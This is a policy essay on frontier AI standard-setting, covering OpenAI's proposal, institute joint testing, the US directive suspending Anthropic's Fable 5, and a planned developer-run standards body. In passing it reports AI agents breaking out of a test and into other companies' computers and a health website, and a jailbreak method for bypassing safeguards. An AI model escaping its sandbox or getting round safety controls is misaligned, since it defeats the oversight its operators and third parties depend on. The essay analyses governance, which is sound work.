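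Governments can follow Kratsios's advice to build their own expertise and still cooperate. A country with a competent institute can check an American test result instead of having to trust it.

### OpenAI's proposal of 21 September 2026

Sam Altman first suggested an American-led forum in the Financial Times in July. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". That offer would have given governments a strong reason to comply. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two days before Altman addressed the Security Council, relies more on persuasion.

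Under OpenAI's proposal, the United States would begin by bringing other countries together. OpenAI considers the country "well positioned to lead" because of its strength in AI and its central place in finance, trade and defence. The company expects a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" without American leadership, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*.

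Existing institutes would then supply the technical knowledge. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the countries OpenAI named: Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting and consult academics, independent experts, and developers of open and closed models. Capability benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier.

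The participants would next agree on common measurements. OpenAI is particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors. It says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. A common measure would show how much of each company's research AI does on its own. At present, one company might count the code its models write and another the experiments they choose, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. The standards could also specify which automated research needs immediate human review.

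Incident reports would follow a common format too. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*) that governments would use the same severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents both in testing and in the outside world. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been hard to classify under such a scheme because it began in a test and ended on another company's computers. The proposal also includes the secure warning channels that Altman requested at the Security Council.

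Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models".

OpenAI had already asked for more in the United States. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted CAISI to run mandatory tests on the most powerful models before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a launch. The two proposals are compatible, since a country could make the common tests compulsory by law. But the June proposal leaves unclear what should happen if CAISI finds a model too dangerous to release, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The September proposal has the same gap, because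 even if ten institutes agreed that a model had become dangerous, each government would still have to decide alone whether to act.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these rules. The Decoder suggests that compulsory American testing would favour large, rich companies and might keep cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. OpenAI says, however, that the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models.

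InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) says OpenAI hopes to address fragmented national rules, the difficulty of collective action and the uneven spread of expertise. Common tests would reduce fragmentation, and shared training could spread expertise. Collective action is harder to achieve, because any country could still decline to require a costly safeguard.

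OpenAI cites aviation, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Those standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A state that departs from one has to notify the agency, so other countries know where its practice differs. The example therefore supports a UN body at least as well as it supports a process run from the Commerce Department.

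### How the institutes test together

The institutes already have a network, launched by CAISI's predecessor in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For a joint test, several institutes choose a model and agree on the tasks, settings and scoring. They then run the tests separately, compare results and look for the cause of any difference.

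In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up information missing from a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. In 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

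A simple calculation shows why the settings matter. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will record success 10 per cent of the time. For an institute that allows ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, or 65 per cent.

Both figures are correct, but each alone would give a minister a very different idea of the danger. Once the institutes have found such a difference, they can specify the number of attempts in the written method, which can then become the first draft of a standard.

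Llama was convenient to test because anyone can download its weights. The institutes would need the developer's permission to repeat the exercise on the newest closed model, and the American government might object to sharing the model. The network also has no regulatory power, so a country can join a test and ignore the result.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) makes the fullest case for letting institutes help write the standards. The institutes employ technical experts, belong to governments, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. The paper compares three possible groups of countries by how quickly they could respond to new technology, how widely others would trust their standards, and how much expertise they would have.

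| Who would cooperate | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that first signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A broad membership like that of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. SC 42 is marked low for responsiveness with good reason, because it waits for its members to propose projects and usually revises a standard only every five years. ISO and the IEC also sell their standards, while institutes don't depend on sales. But the institutes had done little standard-setting by 2024, so their speed could only be predicted.

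The paper's choice of topics is harder to defend. It suggests that the Seoul group set safety thresholds for frontier models, because its members have similar values and tolerance for risk. That would make agreement easier, but thresholds determine how much danger people outside the group must live with, so low legitimacy does the most harm there. The Seoul group is better placed to draft test methods, which other countries can check by running the tests themselves. For the United States and China, the paper suggests standards such as plans for responding to incidents. Their planned incident hotline is a modest step in that direction.

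### Governments acting alone or in small groups

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed frontier safety laws, but Congress has not. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the states' common approach into federal law and then override their own rules, which the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism". In July OpenAI argued that a single national system would be easier to establish because the three laws were similar and the states were large.

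Separate rules can evidently converge without a committee planning it. But this works better among US states than between countries, because Congress can settle any remaining differences. Nobody can override both Australia and Canada if they adopt conflicting tests.

Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government intends to legislate "Australian AI Standards" for every frontier company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and let independent evaluators examine their models. They would also have to report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes in the rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's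 AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice.

The same day, the government released the 18 recommendations from its review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a health website that includes Medicare statistics. It accepted them, including one to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that involve agents. Another was to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents, near misses and weaknesses. The two aims can conflict, because a company may hesitate to report an incident quickly if the regulator can use the report to punish it. A parliamentary committee had proposed wider limits on using reports this way, but the government didn't mention them in its November announcement.

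The government has not said when the law will start, which companies it will cover or what an independent evaluation must include. If the government writes a new test, developers will have to repeat much of their work. Recognising tests by the British or American institute would let it act faster and let its own institute concentrate on checking those tests.

Britain and Norway have chosen a lighter form of cooperation that creates no legal obligations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers from both countries signed on 12 November, provides for exchanges between the British institute and AI Norway on testing, security and the risks of advanced models. It also commits the two countries to look for ways to cooperate on international standards. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. The group's members include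 the United States, China, India and Brazil, so agreement there on even a common form for reporting incidents would reach further than a pact between institutes that already trust one another.

Governments and developers both joined the Paris call of 9 November, set out in the Paris Declaration. BetaKit counted six governments and ten companies at the launch, while the Dutch government's published list has nine of each. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. They also promised to disclose what their models can do and to help develop common technical standards.

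France and Canada can now ask a developer to keep a public promise, which is quicker than waiting for a treaty. The declaration leaves governments in charge, because national authorities establish or recognise the standards. But the signatories haven't explained how anyone would enforce it, and a promise to shut down a failing system needs a definition of failure. Without one, the developer will decide for itself what counts as failure in the middle of an emergency, when it has the most to lose from a shutdown.

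### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

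Fable 5 had gone on general release that week. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic understood that officials believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safety controls. The company said it had received only a spoken description of one narrow method, which involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before the release it had spent thousands of hours testing the controls with the US government, Britain's institute and others.

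General access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The department still had not explained the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

The government acted in an evening, which no international committee could have done, and that was a great advantage if the danger was real. But issuing an order quickly is much easier than writing a standard quickly. The government published no test that Fable 5 had failed and no level of jailbreak resistance that would have been enough, so other developers could not tell whether their own models would be next. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and said that applying the same rule to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

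The directive also came ten days after the executive order that disclaimed any licensing of new models. The two did not formally conflict, because the disclaimer covered only the voluntary testing process and the government used its separate powers over exports. But the distinction made little difference to a company that had submitted its model for testing before release and still lost permission to serve its customers.

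Foreign customers had even less protection. A firm in Nairobi or Madrid that had built Fable 5 into its software lost access to it overnight because of a decision in Washington. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5, but Britain had no say in whether its hospitals or companies could keep using it. OpenAI's September proposal would run international standard-setting through CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department that issued the directive. CAISI does not administer export controls, but other countries have reason to wonder how independent it would be in a dispute.

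The directive has a serious defence, though the government did not make it in public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 because of what it could do in cyberattacks, so a reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards could have given the public something close to the restricted model. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not share, and a detailed explanation might have taught attackers the method. Anthropic had money at stake and was not a neutral judge of the danger. On this view, it was reasonable to suspend a model for 18 days to allow time to investigate, and the company itself extended the suspension to Americans.

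This defence justifies an emergency power better than it justifies the way the government used it. An American criminal can exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, so nationality was a poor measure of risk. It was also hard to apply, because Anthropic and the companies that had built the model into their products would have had to sort their customers by citizenship. Secrecy was easier to justify on the first evening than 18 days later, when the government could at least have said what had changed. Its silence also allowed suspicion that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had influenced the decision, though no public evidence establishes that it did.

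A network of institutes could make the response to such an emergency less arbitrary while leaving the decision to the US government. The government would have to rate the suspected bypass on a common severity scale and share the evidence confidentially with its partners. The British testers already knew Fable 5's safeguards and could have tried to reproduce the bypass within days.

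## The case for a standards body run by the developers

The Fable 5 directive also alarmed Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar directive, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted developers to pay for a standards body that the American government would oversee. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without the government. They could build on the safety rules that developers have been writing for themselves since 2023.

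### The rules developers already write

In a safety framework, a company explains which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. At least 12 companies had published one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

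OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and proposed safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model.

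A company can also change its own rules. The first edition of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, had a threshold for persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe. The 2025 edition dropped it, and OpenAI said it would handle that danger in other ways, such as through its terms of use. The new edition also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment and to stay more protective than the other developer. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but no outsider had to approve them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but developers still decide what goes in them.

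The clause about other developers illustrates the collective action problem Chris Meserole described in India and shows why a company might want a common standard.

The Frontier Model Forum was an early attempt to make these private rules more consistent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its technical reports describe how members set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards. Members have also agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. The reports help new developers learn what others do, but members do not have to follow them.

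### From an essay to a planned Authority

Hassabis published his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. The body he describes would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release. The body would then test them for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The rule could cover models from any country, including those that anyone can download.

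The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help write the early ones, but the body would later create its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

Hassabis's proposal quickly found support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the backers and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei favoured a stricter system, in which a federal agency could block a model's release from its first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

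Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would have overseen the new body. The plan then stalled. Stan writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House reportedly told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

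Little of what followed is on the record. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work in September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies had been talking about safety for several weeks.

The other details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define what the developers' existing voluntary promises mean in practice.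 The working group had not agreed whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough resources.

The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of the people under discussion had reportedly not been approached. As of early December 2026, no launch has been publicly confirmed.

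### How FINRA works

The Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is funded by member fees, writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and monitors the markets for manipulation.

FINRA's power comes from federal law. Firms that trade securities with the public generally have to join. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which normally publishes them for comment and can reject them. It inspects members and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance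 to review the decision. So a private body probably needs public supervision to put a company out of business, even when federal law gives it power.

An AI body with the same powers could, for example, require developers to report every sandbox escape within 72 hours. The body would draft the rule, and the public regulator would approve it. If an inspector later found that a developer had hidden an escape, a disciplinary panel could fine the developer. A developer that refused to pay would face expulsion and could no longer sell its models. The planned Authority could write the 72-hour rule, but neither its founders nor the unnamed sources have explained how it would carry out the later steps.

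| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for most firms that deal with the public | No, but frontier models would later have to pass its tests to enter the US market | No legal basis; membership rules undecided |
| Public approval of rules | Yes, by the SEC | Federal oversight, with no details on approving rules | No government oversight |
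| Fines | Yes | Not mentioned | Not set out |
| Expulsion that ends a business | Yes, subject to review | A model that failed could eventually be barred from the US market | Not set out |
| Independent board members | Yes, more than industry members | A majority, Hassabis told Axios | Not public |

The planned Authority would therefore copy FINRA's private status without, so far, any of the legal powers that make FINRA effective.

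### The White House accord, California and the Dumfries House Principles

The White House accord signed on 29 September 2026 also combines industry rules with some public involvement. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reports that the companies that signed it promised controls and audits and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed. The companies whose chiefs opposed a federal regulator were among them, possibly because a voluntary accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. If the Authority starts work, its three founders will belong to two groups that write standards for the same models, and nobody has explained how the two would fit together.

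Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs India's software industry association, called voluntary approaches like the accord "necessary but woefully insufficient". He wants binding rules on transparency, incident reports and accountability for serious harm.

California's SB 813 offers developers a reward for accepting private oversight. The original 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify developers. A certified developer sued for injury or property damage could have used its certificate as a defence. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's licence, which would have given certifiers a reason to maintain their standards. But developers would have chosen their own certifier, and a strict one might have lost customers to a lenient one. Legislators did not pass the bill that year.

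AB 1405, also from California, requires auditors to enrol with a state agency and lets members of the public report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. A register makes it harder for an auditor with a bad record to find new clients who don't know about it, though it does not prove that an auditor can test a frontier model. Auditors also need something to check against. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an initiative the company supports, which is meant to turn international standards into open specifications for outside assessors.

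The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with technology companies at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, are not standards. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". An auditor couldn't check a company against that principle without knowing what share is proportionate and which harms are foreseeable. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online (2026). Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch. Demis Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, was the best-known industry backer.

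### What the developers can offer

Developers know more than anyone about how frontier models behave and fail. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July, OpenAI had the logs, the test software and the engineers who had built the agents and the software. A standards body that collected such cases from three developers could notice a pattern that none of them would see alone, and write a rule for isolating agents that works in a real laboratory. Industry money could also pay for the specialists and computing that large tests need, which the UN and most governments would struggle to afford.

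This is a good argument for having developers' staff help draft the standards, but not necessarily for giving the companies control, because an ISO committee or a safety institute could borrow the same engineers.

Access to models is a stronger advantage. Developers can agree by contract to give evaluators access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which requires no treaty or new law. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. They propose a single agreement that commits companies to several years of both funding and model access, so that none can quietly withdraw either. If the body's founders signed such a contract, evaluators would have more secure access than CAISI has now.

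A small group of companies can also act quickly. If one of them found a new way for agents to escape a sandbox, its rivals could change their tests within days and write the common rule afterwards.

Finally, a developer can apply a rule wherever it operates, so better isolation of OpenAI's agents would protect computers in Australia too. Kahn suggests that a strict American body could in practice set standards for the world, just as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration to judge new medicines. But that agency can keep a drug off the American market, and the Authority would need a similar power, or a very good reputation, before other governments relied on its judgement.

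### Conflict of interest

A developer loses money whenever a test delays a release, so the Authority's founders would have a reason to write easy tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate securities the banks wanted to sell, and many of those ratings were far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to AI companies that fund their own evaluators.

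FINRA has real powers and a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but critics still accuse it of leniency. Kahn reports that FINRA did not label any high-risk brokerage "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

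Bennett's complaint would apply even more to frontier AI. Suppose that a developer can earn 300 million dollars by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early, and that inspectors catch half of such violations. For the expected fine to cancel the gain, the fine would have to be

300 million ÷ 0.5 = 600 million dollars.

A body that depends on a few large members for its budget would find it hard to impose a fine like that on one of them.

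Supporters can reply that an independent board would reduce the problem. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts over time. They would split the work. AI companies would fund none of the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, but they would pay for shared testing tools. Research institutes and non-profits would carry out the evaluations. This is a better design than an industry-funded body that does all three, but it leaves the developers with much less control than the reported plan seems to give them. If the founders accepted it, they would have a good answer to this objection.

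### Antitrust limits

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. A shared form for incident reports is easy to defend because customers lose nothing by it, but a joint decision to delay new models is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy. Hassabis's proposal included both kinds of cooperation.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Lehane argues that the current safety talks don't need a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's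 *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller agrees that existing law allows the companies to do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The Trump administration has dismissed the request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The bill would protect an Authority's incident reports, but not an agreement to delay releases.

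Courts have long allowed competitors to write standards together, but not by any method they choose. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had filled a standards meeting with recruits who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the code. The Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel company immunity from an antitrust suit. A 2004 law gives some protection to standards organisations whose procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals, but it does not cover the companies that take part. An Authority that adopted such procedures would face less legal risk and be fairer.

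Federal oversight could have protected the founders further. In *Gordon v New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had assigned the SEC to supervise those commissions. The failed executive order could not have created the same immunity without a supporting statute. But a body that Congress placed under a public regulator could probably coordinate a slowdown that would be very risky for the planned Authority to attempt.

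### Rivals and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objects to letting his competitors write the guardrails but doesn't oppose guardrails themselves, and Cohere later joined the Paris call.

A standard can put a competitor at a disadvantage without naming it. In *The "Safety" Cartel*, aicentral points out that a company that helps to set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. A test that takes 400 engineers a month might be a nuisance to Google but impossible for a smaller company. The founders are also not entirely independent of one another, since Google owns a stake in Anthropic.

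Open-weight developers, which let anyone download a model's parameters, can submit a model for tests before release as easily as other developers. But they can't recall copies that have already been downloaded, and they often don't know how people use them. If the Authority required every developer to monitor users or to shut down a dangerous model within an hour, no open-weight developer could comply. Such a rule might be justified for a model that could help to start an epidemic, but it would also benefit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sell access to closed models.

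Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable models, which would exempt most start-ups and universities. 李 writes that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face evaluation in the first round, but might later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid the cost of evaluation at first, but could later have to obey standards they had no part in writing, because the founders have not decided who may join.

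Leaving out smaller and open-weight developers would also weaken the case for the Authority on safety grounds. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. An attacker blocked by the safeguards on members' models could use one from a developer outside the Authority. The Authority would answer its critics better if it gave smaller and open-weight developers votes from the start, published its drafts, and made every founder show why a less expensive test would not be enough.

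### Leaving the Authority

A developer that left the planned Authority could keep selling the same models to the same customers, whereas a brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public. The founders would be most tempted to leave when a rule mattered most, for example if the Authority asked them to hold back a profitable model while a rival outside the group released its own.

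The founders could use contracts to discourage members from leaving. Each might deposit a large sum that it would lose if it left without a year's notice, and promise to complete any evaluation already under way. Insurers and large customers could insist on membership, and a developer that broke a public promise might face action for deceiving consumers. None of this needs a new law. But a private body would have to be most careful with its harshest penalties, because members that jointly refused to do business with a developer that had left, for instance by denying it Google's cloud computing, could be accused of an illegal boycott.

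Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules, but told Fortune that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies comply. Hassabis's proposal at least described such a path, in which voluntary review would become a condition for entering the American market. The Authority cannot complete that path alone, because only a government can keep a model off the market. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff they would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead. That may be the only way to start soon. The founders could still commit in the Authority's charter to supporting compulsory testing once the tests reach a stated level of reliability, and let outsiders judge when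 they have.

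## Whether formal standard-setting can keep pace with frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their Authority about half a year after Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body. ISO takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a single standard, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Critics of formal standard-setting conclude that a committee working by consensus will finish after the technology has changed. The ITU, which runs such committees itself, wrote in its 2025 governance report that procedures of this length "cannot keep pace" with AI agents. Defenders reply that rules for managing risk go out of date much more slowly than tests, and that standards bodies have quicker procedures for urgent work.

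### Drafting times

The documents that govern AI developers, or soon will, have taken anything from two months to more than three years.

| Document | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | October 2020, project plan approved | December 2023, publication | 38 months |
| EN 18286, quality management for high-risk systems | May 2023, Commission's request | July 2026, publication; October 2026, citation | 38 months, or 41 to citation |
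| EN 18228, risk management for high-risk systems | April 2024, project opened | Unfinished; public enquiry closed July 2026 | 27 months to the end of the enquiry |
| EU Code of Practice | Autumn 2024, drafting began | July 2025, publication | About 9 months |
| US framework for testing cyber capabilities | June 2026, executive order | August 2026, finalised but unpublished | About 2 months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, second edition | December 2023, first edition | April 2025, publication | At most 16 months |

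The dates for EN 18228 come from two national standards bodies, Germany's DIN (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) and Serbia's ISS (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 each took 38 months, but the European figure depends on the starting date. It counts from May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (2024) explains that the European organisations could not officially aim at harmonised standards until the law passed, so they began with drafts that could serve as a basis for them. Counting from the Act's publication in July 2024 gives 24 months. Critics could equally count from May 2022, when the Commission released the first draft of its request, which gives 50 months.

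The documents that were finished quickly needed agreement from fewer people, and OpenAI's needed only the company's own approval. The chairs of the EU Code took comments from hundreds of participants but did not need their agreement. They still missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. The Code came out on 10 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The American framework covers only one kind of danger, and nobody outside the process can check its quality.

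A UN treaty would probably take longer than any of these. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, 13 years after the climate convention was adopted.

### Why the European standards were late

CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines for the high-risk standards, first April 2025 and then August 2025, the European Parliamentary Research Service reports. According to a presentation to the Council of the European Union, the standards were late because they were the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Roberts and Ziosi heard about similar inexperience at other standards bodies, where newcomers reopened points on which the committee had nearly agreed. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down, and that harmonised standards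 for other laws have also been late.

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC's committees stopped the joint AI committee, JTC 21, from registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that the boards accepted that some of the postponed proposals met a market need. A company that wanted a European standard for AI agents, for instance, would have had to wait.

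Two weeks later the boards adopted further measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see for information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. They called these measures exceptional and temporary.

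Several of the people involved objected at once, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that committee members feared that consensus would suffer. Their concern was reasonable, because an expert who finds a mistake during the enquiry can normally expect the committee to correct it before publication. Under the emergency rules, companies might follow the mistaken version for years and, if the Commission had cited it, enjoy a presumption of conformity.

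The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. By 21 October, only EN 18286 had reached the Official Journal, and the rest were still in development.

By then the EU had postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to slow governments, some of which had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

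When she proposed the delay, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replies that Brussels only bought itself time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that setting standards faster would not fix.

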